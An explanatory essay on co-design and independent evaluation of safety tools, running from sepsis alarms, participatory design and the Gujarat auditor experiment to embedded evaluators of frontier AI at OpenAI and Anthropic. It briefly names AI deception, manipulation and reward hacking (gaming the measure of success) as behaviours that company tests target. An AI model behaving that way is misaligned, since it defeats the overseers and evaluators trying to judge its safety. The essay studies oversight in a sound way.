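# Should the users of a safety tool help build and evaluate it? Co-design and independent evaluation in forensics, medical devices and frontier AI

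## Who builds, who uses and who judges a safety tool

A safety tool is an instrument, program, test or procedure for detecting, measuring or preventing harm. Examples include software that compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's, a hospital alarm for sepsis (the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection), and a test of whether an AI model deceives its users. The people who will use a tool every day know the work it must fit into, which is a good reason to involve them in designing and evaluating it. But they often have a stake in the result of the evaluation, so there is also reason to leave the final judgment to others.

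In 2016, the leadership of Duke University's health system in North Carolina put clinicians on a team with statisticians, data scientists and data engineers to improve the detection and treatment of sepsis. The team made Sepsis Watch, a program that uses electronic health records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. Sendak and colleagues report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that frontline staff took a large part in designing the model, the application and the working routine around them. This is an example of co-design, in which future users help decide what a tool does and how it does it, rather than only giving opinions when asked.

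The other answer is to bring in an outside judge. In November 2026 the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its plan for six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI has internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task). Transluce did not write those tests and takes no payment from OpenAI. Its job is to find out how well the tests capture the behaviour they target.

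### The three roles and the party under judgement

The *tool builder* designs and makes the safety tool. The *operator* is the organisation or profession that uses it in daily work. The *evaluator* decides whether the tool works, or uses the tool to decide whether a system is safe. Transluce does the first job when it reviews OpenAI's tests, and the terms of the pilot also allow it to do the second by running its own tests on OpenAI's models.

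The builder, user and evaluator of a safety tool can be three separate bodies, as when a hospital buys an alarm from a manufacturer and a university team tests it. Often one body holds two of these roles. Duke both built and operated its tool, and Sendak and colleagues describe three partnerships with internal and external research groups to evaluate it. A manufacturer that runs the only accuracy study of its own device is both builder and evaluator. One body can also hold all three roles, which is common among companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. At firms in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, internal teams usually assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards suffice, and third parties may complement that work, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025).

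It is hard to separate the people who build a safety test from those who run it and judge the results. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that whoever interprets a test result may need to know in detail how the test was made. Some tests also need repeated tuning to one particular model, so building them takes as much access to the model as running them. The memo compares four options for who builds AI evaluations: government institutes alone, government institutes with contractors, outside groups funded by grants, or AI companies themselves. Companies have much of the expertise and can build evaluations cheaply, but they have a conflict of interest because they gain the most from a good result. Government institutes are more independent but use more public resources.

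It also matters who the operator uses the tool on. A forensic laboratory uses it on suspects (New York City's laboratory wrote its own DNA software), and a hospital uses it on patients. Both have a reputation to protect, but each result is about somebody else. An AI company that uses a tool on its own models, as Anthropic does with its auditing tool Petri, is also judging itself, and an alarming result can delay its own product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting pressure on safety teams, which may have to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a release date. Advice to "involve the users" therefore means different things in different fields. Doctors who help design a sepsis alarm mostly want it to sound when a patient is ill. An AI company also wants to know about dangers, but it has a commercial reason to prefer that its tools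 raise no alarm.

### Two kinds of embedding

People in this debate use "embedded" for two different arrangements. An *embedded operator* is a future user who works inside the team that builds or tests the tool. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes an example at Duke, where clinicians and administrators worked with data scientists, while a model was still being developed, to decide how the hospital should respond to its output. An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside the organisation under evaluation, with access close to an employee's. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire,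 METR and Transluce. Embedded evaluators' access varies, and Transluce says its own is not comparable to an employee's.

The argument for embedding operators in the team that builds a safety tool is that they know the work. A nurse, for example, can tell an engineer that nobody will look at a second screen during a night shift. The worry is that people grow attached to what they helped make and then judge it too leniently.

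The argument for embedded evaluators is that they can see evidence outsiders miss. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before release, yet some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when the company uses a model internally. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo gives the example of the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and traces it to a stage well before any final test. The worry about embedding evaluators is capture, in which they drift towards the interests or outlook of the company they oversee.

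So evidence that nurses improve an alarm is little help in judging whether METR can stay candid while working inside Anthropic. Both worries apply when an AI company lends an engineer to an outside group that is building a test for the company's models, because that engineer is an embedded operator who comes from the company being judged.

### Accuracy, fit and uptake

A safety tool's usefulness has at least three parts. *Accuracy* is how reliably the tool flags real harm without raising false alarms. *Fit* is whether the result reaches the right person in time and in a form that person can use. *Uptake* is whether people use the tool and act on its results.

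Sepsis Watch shows how accuracy, fit and uptake differ as engineering problems. To make the model accurate, the builders analysed 42,000 hospital stays and 32 million data points. It predicts whether a patient will meet their definition of sepsis within the next four hours. Fit depended on facts about the hospital. Nearly 68% of sepsis cases there began within 24 hours of the start of the patient's visit, which makes the emergency department a sensible place to look. The team also built a web application that lists patients for the staff, but neither accuracy nor fit guarantees that staff will use the tool.

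The figures that are easiest to collect don't show whether a tool improves care either. According to the 2025 review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, the system ran 99.34% of the time during a six-month pilot, and on an average day 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk. These figures show that the program worked as software. The review also credits it with better care, but the rates it gives, about 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours and about 90% having blood cultures taken, are from before the launch. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found studies that measured deaths, adherence to alerts or time to treatment, but their designs varied so much that pooling the results would have meant little. There is even less evidence for AI evaluation. *Toward Third-Party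 Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) observes that few of the available resources come with evidence of usability or effectiveness in practice.

A small calculation shows why uptake deserves the same attention as accuracy. All the numbers in it are invented. A hospital sees 1,000 cases of sepsis a year and must choose between two alarms. As a rough rule,

harm caught = share of cases detected × share of alerts that staff act on.

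Outside engineers built tool A. It detects 90% of cases, but it interrupts staff at bad moments, and they act on half of its alerts. A team that included the hospital's nurses built tool B. Its builders report that it detects 70% of cases, and staff act on 70% of its alerts.

| | Tool A | Tool B, as its builders report it | Tool B, as it really performs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases detected | 90% | 70% | 60% |
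| Alerts that staff act on | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Harm caught | 45% | 49% | 42% |
| Patients per 1,000 | 450 | 490 | 420 |

On the reported figures, the hospital should buy B, the less accurate tool, because it will catch 40 more patients a year than A. But if the builders' figure for B's detection rate is ten points too high, B will catch 420 patients, 30 fewer than A, and the hospital will have made the wrong choice. The two tools catch the same number of patients when B's detection rate times 0.7 equals 0.45, which is a detection rate of about 64%. The right choice depends on whether B's true rate is above or below that, and the hospital cannot learn this from the nurses' enthusiasm, however well founded.

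The rule assumes that false alarms have no downside and that staff respond equally often to real and false alerts. It also holds uptake fixed, although people who hear too many false alarms may well stop responding. A fuller model would move the tipping point but not remove it.

Builders can report inflated figures for a tool's performance without being dishonest. They may test it on the same patients they used to tune it, or reasonably decide for themselves what counts as a case. Duke's team wrote its own digital definition of sepsis and trained the model to predict that, so a detection rate based on that definition measures agreement with the team. Testing at another hospital helps with part of the problem because it shows whether the model stays accurate there, but who runs the test and who sets the definition are separate questions. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence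 in Sepsis Management* describes a later study of this kind, in which Valan and colleagues validated the model on 205,005 patient visits in four emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health.

### Money, organisation, evidence and publication

An evaluator is independent when it can choose the questions, see the evidence, reach conclusions and publish them without depending on the party it is judging. Brundage and colleagues explain why this is rare. A company's own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders with no conflict of interest often cannot see enough to assess the risk. An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others, so it helps to consider four parts of independence separately.

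Money is the most familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In an open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum and more than 100 signatories also ruled out any payment that depends on the findings. Such rules cover the obvious cases, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the Forum's more detailed written standard overlooks pending job offers and donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Thurnherr and colleagues note that evaluators who rely on repeat business have a milder conflict, because they have a financial incentive to keep the customer happy.

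Organisation covers who owns and governs the evaluator, who picks its staff and who sets its questions. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler form of dependence. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, researchers at Kenya's AI safety institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. They were credited as co-authors but did not gain control over the test. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model. The same can happen in co-design, where users who help design a tool may have no say in how it is later evaluated.

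Transluce can study a handful of models, including their raw written reasoning, and can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Bak-Coleman argues that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient this time, and a written standard cannot easily remove that incentive.

The last question is who controls publication. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually deep access and could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done this, but readers still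 have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Transluce also accepted limits on publication in exchange for closer access. It has editorial control of its report but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

### Testing to improve and testing to decide

How much of this independence an evaluator needs depends on what the test is for. *Formative evaluation* tests a tool during development to improve it, while *summative evaluation* tests a finished tool to decide whether to rely on it. In formative work, closeness to the builders is mostly an advantage. The tester should know them, tell them quickly what is wrong and watch them fix it, and keeping the results private does little harm. An embedded operator is well suited to this work. A summative evaluator must be able to recommend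 against the tool and to share that recommendation beyond the builders.

A formative result can mislead when it is presented as a summative one. Suppose the builders of tool B tested it ten times on the same patient records and corrected it after each round. The tenth score would partly measure how well they had learned those records, and an honest team could reach 70% this way. The remedy is to test the finished tool on new cases, preferably with someone else in charge.

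Evaluation is hard to separate from development with AI models. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which British and American government institutes tested models shortly before release and found safety problems, which the companies then fixed. The tests had become part of development, and the repaired models needed to be checked again. Even without such repairs, companies keep changing their models and the software around them, so an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit state its assumptions, so that its conclusions lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

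## What theory predicts: better tools, weaker scrutiny

Scandinavian trade unions did much to develop the idea that users should help design their tools. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to do its own research on the computer systems that employers were bringing into factories, and worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, call the project the first major research in Norway that a union carried out without the employers.

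The first plan was a conventional one in which two researchers and two union officials would study computerised planning and local unions at four workplaces would comment. But as Pelle Ehn recounts in *Scandinavian Design*, the union members could not apply the findings to their daily work, so the local unions began choosing the problems, with the researchers assisting them. Groups of workers met at least twice a week for two or three hours. The best-known result was a series of "data agreements" with employers. The national agreement of April 1975 required managers to tell shop stewards about matters relating to computer systems before putting decisions into effect, to do so in language that non-specialists could follow, and to give the stewards access to the documentation.

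Ehn, who worked on two later projects of this kind, argues that users should be involved both because workers have a right to a say in decisions about their work and because they have skills that designers lack.

### A seat on the project group

Union representation on project groups was not enough to secure workers' right to a say. In 1974 Sweden's State Railways told the union at its locomotive repair shop in Örebro that it would introduce a planning system, ISA-KLAR. The system broke repair work into steps as small as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin, with a set order, timing and tool for each. Management formed project groups to bring it in and put at least one union representative on each. After two years the union was still unhappy with its lack of influence, and it turned to DEMOS, a research project on which Ehn worked.

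Ehn judges that the union's chance of shaping the system through the project groups was "more or less illusory". The groups talked about technical matters, and their agenda never included how the shop would plan its work in future. So the union set up its own group of 14 people, studied ISA-KLAR with the researchers' help, and concluded that the system had to stop until both sides agreed on rules for its design and use. Management accepted this. Repair workers on new planning groups then proposed that teams should plan their own work and that everyone should learn the whole repair cycle.

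Ehn concludes that a union needs, above all, a parallel and independent way of building its own knowledge. The founders of co-design therefore also wanted independence, but for the users rather than for an outside judge. It is harder to tell how much the union's work achieved at Örebro. Ehn and his colleagues did not evaluate the long-term effects, and the later report he cites also mentions a new managing director who already shared much of the union's view of efficient organisation.

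### Skill that people cannot put into words

The argument from skill is clearest in UTOPIA, a project begun in 1981 to design computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. According to Sjögren and Sundblad, in *Co-operative Design*, the Nordic graphic workers' unions started it. The researchers first used data-flow diagrams to talk with typographers, which went badly. Talks went much better once they built mock-ups, including an empty cardboard box with "desktop laser printer" written on top. In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, but the box reminded the typographers of a proofing machine from the days of lead type, and they could work out what a new version would do for them.

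Ehn explains the change with a comparison from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein: people who know the height of Mont Blanc can state it, but people who know how a clarinet sounds can't put that knowledge into a sentence. A typographer's sense of a balanced page is like knowing the sound of a clarinet. An interview will miss most of it, so the typographer has to lay out a page on something that resembles the future tool. The same would apply to a nurse's sense of when an alarm will be a nuisance.

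Ehn acknowledges that a focus on existing skills may get in the way of radically new designs, and that most users in these projects found design work boring, some to the point of dropping out. UTOPIA's system was never properly tested on the market. Several newspapers tried it, but the supplier ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company that mainly wanted the image processing. The project showed that typographers could help design a working system, but it did not compare that system with one that engineers had designed alone.

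### Knowledge that is expensive to move

Eric von Hippel, an innovation researcher at MIT, reached a similar conclusion on economic rather than political grounds. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, von Hippel (1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. He cites David Teece's study of 26 international technology transfers, in which passing on the know-how took between 2% and 59% of a project's costs, and 19% on average.

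This expense comes partly from tacit skill, but also from people not knowing in advance which facts will matter. Von Hippel quotes a scientist who explains why a gravity-wave detector is hard to copy. How the original team glued a component might be critical, and they might forget to mention that the technician always weighed it down with a copy of the journal *Physical Review*.

Von Hippel predicts that people will tend to solve a problem where the sticky knowledge is, and that the work will go back and forth if that knowledge is in two places. He and Marcie Tyre followed 27 failures of machines that assemble circuit boards. Engineers moved the work between factory and laboratory about twice per problem on average, and seven times in some cases. Sending all the information to the laboratory at the start would have taken far more work, because it would have meant describing practically the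 whole factory.

When even this shuttling takes too much effort, the parties may divide the task so that each part needs only one body of knowledge. Makers of custom computer chips used to design each chip from a customer's description, build an expensive prototype and then hear what was wrong with it. Later they put their knowledge of manufacturing into design software and let customers lay out the chip's connections themselves. Putting that knowledge into software was worthwhile because every customer needed it, whereas each customer's requirements were different.

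Von Hippel's *Economics of Product Development by Users* also considers the case for specialists, who get better at a kind of problem by solving it repeatedly. He argues that the work still tends to shift back towards users, because their local information is sticky (hard to transfer) and because relying on someone with different interests has costs.

For safety tools, this theory supports co-design more clearly than it supports evaluation by users. The knowledge that shaped a sepsis alarm is hard to transfer, but the finished alarm is software that another hospital can install and test. An outsider can measure how often the alarm is right while knowing fairly little about the original ward, but would need to know a great deal about it to find out why the staff ignore the alarm. Some evaluations of AI companies also require inside knowledge, because the evaluator must know where a model runs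 and who monitors it. Von Hippel's definition also counts the price the holder of information charges, so a company that restricts access makes its information stickier. That is a good reason to put evaluators inside the company, but it also means that the company controls information they need.

### Evaluation for the people who will use it

In *Utilization-Focused Evaluation*, Patton (2000) applies similar reasoning to evaluation itself. He holds that an evaluation is only as good as the use people make of it, and that use is "too important to be left to evaluators". The evaluator should begin by finding the particular people who will act on the results, whom he calls the primary intended users. These users then help choose the questions and methods, interpret the data and write the recommendations.

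He expects this to work because people who take part in an evaluation understand it better and feel that it belongs to them, so they are more likely to act on it. He answers concerns about rigour by arguing that decision-makers want accurate data as well as useful data, and that a skilled evaluator can teach them enough about methods to weigh the options. He may be right, but his argument is stronger on uptake than on accuracy, because a feeling of ownership makes people more likely to act on a finding whether or not it is correct.

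Patton thinks only some evaluators should be close to the users. In his example of a small rural leadership programme, whose designers want to improve it, the evaluator needs the trust of the people running the programme. His other example is a national evaluation of Food Stamps, the American scheme that helps poor families buy food. Its intended users are congressional oversight committees, and it would be of little use to them unless the evaluator were independent and politically neutral. In a 2009 brief for the agricultural research initiative ILAC, Patton and Douglas Horton add that evaluators sometimes have to persuade users that a report covering weaknesses as well as strengths is in their long-term interest.

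On this view, independence is one of the things users may need, and a lot depends on who counts as a user. An AI company might commission a test for the managers who decide whether to release a model, and help design it with them in mind. A regulator or insurer that later uses the same test is relying on an evaluation that someone else shaped for another purpose. Staff turnover can cause the same problem within one organisation. Patton calls turnover the weakest point of his method, because replacements seldom share the aims of the people who negotiated the evaluation.

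### Participation without influence

Some of the sharpest critics of co-design want more of it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", where a show of involvement hides how little say people have. They point out that much participation is unpaid work. For example, someone who sorts photographs to pass a website's reCAPTCHA test is also helping to train a machine-learning system. Consultation can also be a show. As cities began to require participation workshops before granting permits, some workshops became performances in which experts did not take participants' needs into account. Sloane, Moss and colleagues prefer long partnerships that benefit both sides, but doubt that companies can easily sustain them.

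Their point about scale matters most for safety tools. Technology companies want products that spread to new places at little extra cost, but participation is tied to the place where it happened and loses value as the product spreads. An alarm that suits nurses in one emergency department may work badly in another hospital, so a buyer there learns little from being told that clinicians helped design it.

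*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) asks who gains from participation. It builds on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 argument that, unless power is redistributed, participation merely lets the powerful claim to have considered everybody. In one of the paper's cases, the Data Card Playbook, a participatory method for documenting datasets, gives people fixed roles and tasks. They can improve the documentation but have little or no room to discuss what the resulting AI system should be for. In another case, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018, and then refused companies access to the recordings. The union representatives on the project groups at Örebro were in a position more like that of the Playbook's users until the union began its own investigation.

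Birhane and colleagues concede that the benefits of participation are hard to measure, because many, such as a sense of empowerment, are gradual and intangible. They suggest that the measures may be at fault. That is a fair answer for a community project, where empowerment may be the aim. But a safety tool exists to protect people such as patients or suspects, who mostly had no part in making it, so if co-design improves the tool, it should prevent more harm. Token participation may even do damage, because it adds no knowledge to the tool, but outsiders may take the users' names on the report as a sign that the tool works.

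### The dispute over empowerment evaluation

David Fetterman took user involvement further than Patton. As president of the American Evaluation Association in 1993, he introduced *empowerment evaluation*, in which a programme's staff and participants evaluate it themselves while a professional evaluator coaches them. *Celebrating the 21st anniversary of empowerment evaluation with our critical friends* (Fetterman and Wandersman, 2017) reports its use in more than 16 countries, from Google's offices to South African townships.

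The proposal angered some leading evaluators. *The Debate*, a collection of extracts from the exchange, includes a passage in which Daniel Stufflebeam called some popular new ideas of evaluation inadequate and potentially counterproductive. His 1994 article named empowerment evaluation as the direction the field should not take. The blog post *Neither too narrow nor too broad* quotes what he wrote with Anthony Shinkfield in 2007, that training disadvantaged groups to evaluate themselves is laudable but "is not evaluation". The post replies that the purpose is to build a group's ability to evaluate, and that people are more likely to believe and carry out their own recommendations.

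Michael Scriven (2017), in *Empowerment evaluation 21 years later*, objects that staff who judge their own efforts are "a paradigm example of bias-proneness". He adds that they are usually amateurs, often doing their first evaluation, and that their coach is an enthusiast for the method. Such a coach may steer them away from the tougher checks on bias, such as an external team or a hostile critic. Scriven thinks these facts severely compromise an evaluation but do not automatically ruin it.

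One of Fetterman's two answers to his critics, in *Response to Lee Sechrest's Book Review*, is that his approach is no more and no less open to abuse than traditional evaluation. He has a point, since outside evaluators may also depend on the programme for work, but that is a reason to check them as well.

Fetterman's better answer is that he never offered empowerment evaluation as a substitute for other kinds. He and his colleague Abraham Wandersman credit the evaluator Eleanor Chelimsky with showing in 1997 that the two camps were discussing different purposes of evaluation, accountability for one and programme development for the other. This would settle most of the dispute if self-evaluation were used only to improve programmes, but accountability is one of the ten principles that Fetterman and Wandersman list for their approach. A group that has to account for itself to a funder has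 a reason to look good, so in that case Scriven's external team seems necessary.

### What an outsider stands to lose

An evaluator who had no part in building a tool can still depend on the organisation that built it. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of how regulated industries influence regulation. It argues that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep competitors out. A few firms gain enough to make lobbying worthwhile, while the cost is spread so thinly across the public that most people have little reason to follow the details.

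The same imbalance applies to writing a safety test. The company whose product may fail cares a lot about how the test defines failure, and hardly anyone else will read the definition. But Stigler was writing mainly about prices and market entry. Safety rules often impose costs that no firm wanted, so his theory is better at explaining why evaluators face pressure than at predicting that they will give in.

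A small model with invented numbers shows how an evaluator might give in without any bribe. Suppose that an evaluator has found a serious flaw in a company's safety tool and can either publish the finding or soften it. Publishing would improve its reputation with other clients and with funders, which is worth 120 (in thousands of dollars, say). It expects five more contracts with the company. Each is worth 100, made up of 60 in payment after costs and 40 in other benefits of access, such as what its staff learn. If it softens the finding, there is a 10% chance that the company will drop it anyway and all five contracts will be lost. If it publishes, the chance is 50%. Then

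expected loss from publishing = rise in the chance of being dropped × future contracts × value of each,

which is 0.4 × 5 × 100 = 200. That is more than the 120 it would gain, so an evaluator that considers only its own interest softens the finding. The two sides balance at three future contracts, and with fewer than that it would publish.

| Arrangement | Value that depends on the company | Rise in the chance of being dropped | Expected loss | Decision (gain of 120) |
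|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 40 points | 200 | Soften |
| Company doubles the payment | 800 | 40 points | 320 | Soften |
| Independent fund pays, but only for work at this company | 500 | 40 points | 200 | Soften |
| Independent fund pays, and finds equally paid work elsewhere if the company drops the evaluator | 200 | 40 points | 80 | Publish |
| Company commits itself to three of the five contracts | 200 | 40 points | 80 | Publish |
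| Outside body decides on renewal | 500 | 10 points | 50 | Publish |
| One contract, no renewal | 0 | – | 0 | Publish |

The pressure on the evaluator comes from possible future contracts. Higher pay makes it worse, because the evaluator has more to lose. Banning payments that depend on the findings has no effect, because the current contract already pays the same whatever the evaluator writes.

Independent funding helps only if the evaluator still has an income after the company shuts it out. If the fund pays only for work at that company, the company still controls the evaluator's income. So it matters who chooses the evaluator as well as who pays. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them.

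A company that commits to three contracts protects the evaluator for a time. But as the third contract runs out, the evaluator may again be hoping for five more, and it then has the same incentives it had at the start. A single contract without renewal removes this pressure entirely, but the evaluator leaves just when it has learned how the company works.

The model leaves out conscience and professional duty, which may matter more than the payoffs it includes. It also assigns the same gain to every finding, although a more serious one would probably earn the evaluator more credit. If the gain were 240 instead of 120, the evaluator would publish even at the starting point, so under these assumptions moderate findings are the most likely to go unpublished. The company's reaction is fixed in the model, but in practice a company might keep a critic because dropping one looks bad, or other companies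 might avoid the evaluator as well. The model also omits the option of reporting the flaw privately and seeing it fixed, which may protect people sooner than publication would. Finally, it starts after the company has chosen its evaluator, so it leaves out candid evaluators who were never invited.

### Capture without self-interest

The model also assumes that the evaluator can recognise a bad finding. Research on regulators gives some reason to doubt this. In *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied inspectors of Australian nursing homes. They distinguished three attitudes that people tend to group together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' problems in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. An inspector can have one without the others. Makkai and Braithwaite saw capture as more a problem of situations than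 of individuals. If they are right, screening evaluators for past jobs in the industry will detect only some of it. Sympathy may even be useful, because an evaluator who understands why a safety team is overworked can describe the problem better, as long as the problem still goes into the report.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), James Kwak argued that financial regulators are more inclined to accept a view when it comes from people they regard as their own kind, people of higher status, or people they know socially. The regulators don't need to be paid for this to happen, and they may sincerely believe that they are serving the public. All three influences could operate when METR's staff work alongside Anthropic's, or when any small community of specialists supplies both the builders and the evaluators. None of the arrangements in the table would do much to reduce these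 influences.

Cultural capture is hard to prove because outsiders can't tell whether a regulator accepted a good argument or deferred to a friend. A critic could therefore attribute almost any agreement to capture. A convincing test would have to give similar evidence to people with different relationships to the regulated industry and compare their conclusions.

If Kwak is right, though, co-design and capture have a common cause. Ehn writes that truly participatory design requires designers and users to share a language and a social and cultural background. Patton wants users to feel that an evaluation is theirs. Under these conditions, people pass on what they cannot easily put into words, but Kwak would also expect them to stop questioning one another. Doing co-design more carefully may therefore not remove the bias, since closer cooperation could strengthen both effects.

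### A third party at the table

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite accept that closeness has both effects, but they try to preserve it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they start from a game between a firm, which can comply or evade, and a regulator, which can be flexible or enforce the rules strictly. If the firm evades and the regulator punishes every breach, both spend heavily on the conflict. Both do better if the firm makes an honest effort to comply and the regulator gives it time to correct breaches. But the regulator can safely be flexible only if it can retaliate later against a firm that cheats. Cooperation therefore depends on repeated dealings and regulatory discretion, which capture also requires.

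Breaking up the relationship between regulator and firm, for example by rotating inspectors often, would weaken cooperation as well as capture. Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a third party instead, an arrangement they call *tripartism*. A public-interest group, such as a union or a consumer organisation, would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and be able to prosecute the firm under the same law. The regulator could still be flexible, but it could not give in to the firm without the group knowing.

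They do not think all capture is harmful. When a regulator overlooks a technical breach in return for a larger safety improvement, everyone may be better off. The third party's role is to object to bargains that benefit only the firm and the regulator.

In the model of repeated access, a third party works by making it risky for the evaluator to soften a report. Suppose a public-interest group sees the same evidence as the evaluator and has a 50% chance of exposing a softened finding, in which case the evaluator would lose reputation worth 200. Softening then carries an expected loss of 100. Publishing the finding unsoftened avoids that loss and gains the evaluator 120, for a total benefit of 220. This exceeds the expected loss of 200 from publishing, so the evaluator publishes, even though nothing about its payment or renewal has changed.

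The union at Örebro gained influence after it acquired some of these powers. Its representatives began with seats on the project groups and achieved little until the union had its own information, its own experts and enough backing from the central union to get the system stopped. So a user representative on the board of a safety tool may be a weak check unless that person can see the test data and take an objection elsewhere.

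Tripartism also has weaknesses. A firm can court a public-interest group just as it courts a regulator, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to take the seat from one that has become too lenient. A zealous group could instead treat every compromise as a betrayal and push the firm and the regulator back into open conflict. The group also needs people who can understand the evidence, and in a technical field it may have to hire them from the same small community as the firm and the regulator do.

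Secrecy is a further obstacle in frontier AI, where companies limit what even invited evaluators may publish. Transluce's full report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind a group with no ties to the firm and the power to take it to court.

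## Controlled experiments on auditors, expert witnesses and co-designers

When an evaluator reaches the conclusion its client wanted, the client may have influenced the evaluator or picked one who already favored that conclusion. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using ordinary records, but they can by assigning evaluators to clients at random. They have done this with pollution auditors and expert witnesses. Other researchers have randomly assigned some people to make a product and others only to inspect it, then asked both groups to put a price on it.

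### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the western Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor and could hire someone else the next time, much like the company in the model of repeated contracts. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed these terms.

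The old system had formal safeguards. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

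The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff of independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically within two weeks.
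- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported only 7% of these plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' repeat readings exceeded it. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

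The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end false reporting. For airborne particles, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeated readings.

Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare each firm with itself, to rule out the possibility that the new system had attracted firms that were already more honest. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system than under the old one.

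About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping the readings because those plants had long records of violations.

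The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. Those plants faced the harshest penalties. When the regulator found a plant at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities, compared with fewer than 10% for plants just over the limit. More truthful audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was ready to punish the violations they revealed.

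### Why the experiment cannot say which part worked

Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much any one part, such as pooled payment or repeated readings, would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. If a pool paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, a plant could keep looking for a lenient one, as in the model of repeated contracts. If the researchers assigned auditors but nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could invent the numbers and still keep the fee.

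The accuracy bonus started a year after the rest of the new system, which gives partial evidence about its effect. When it started, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so some other change that year could have contributed.

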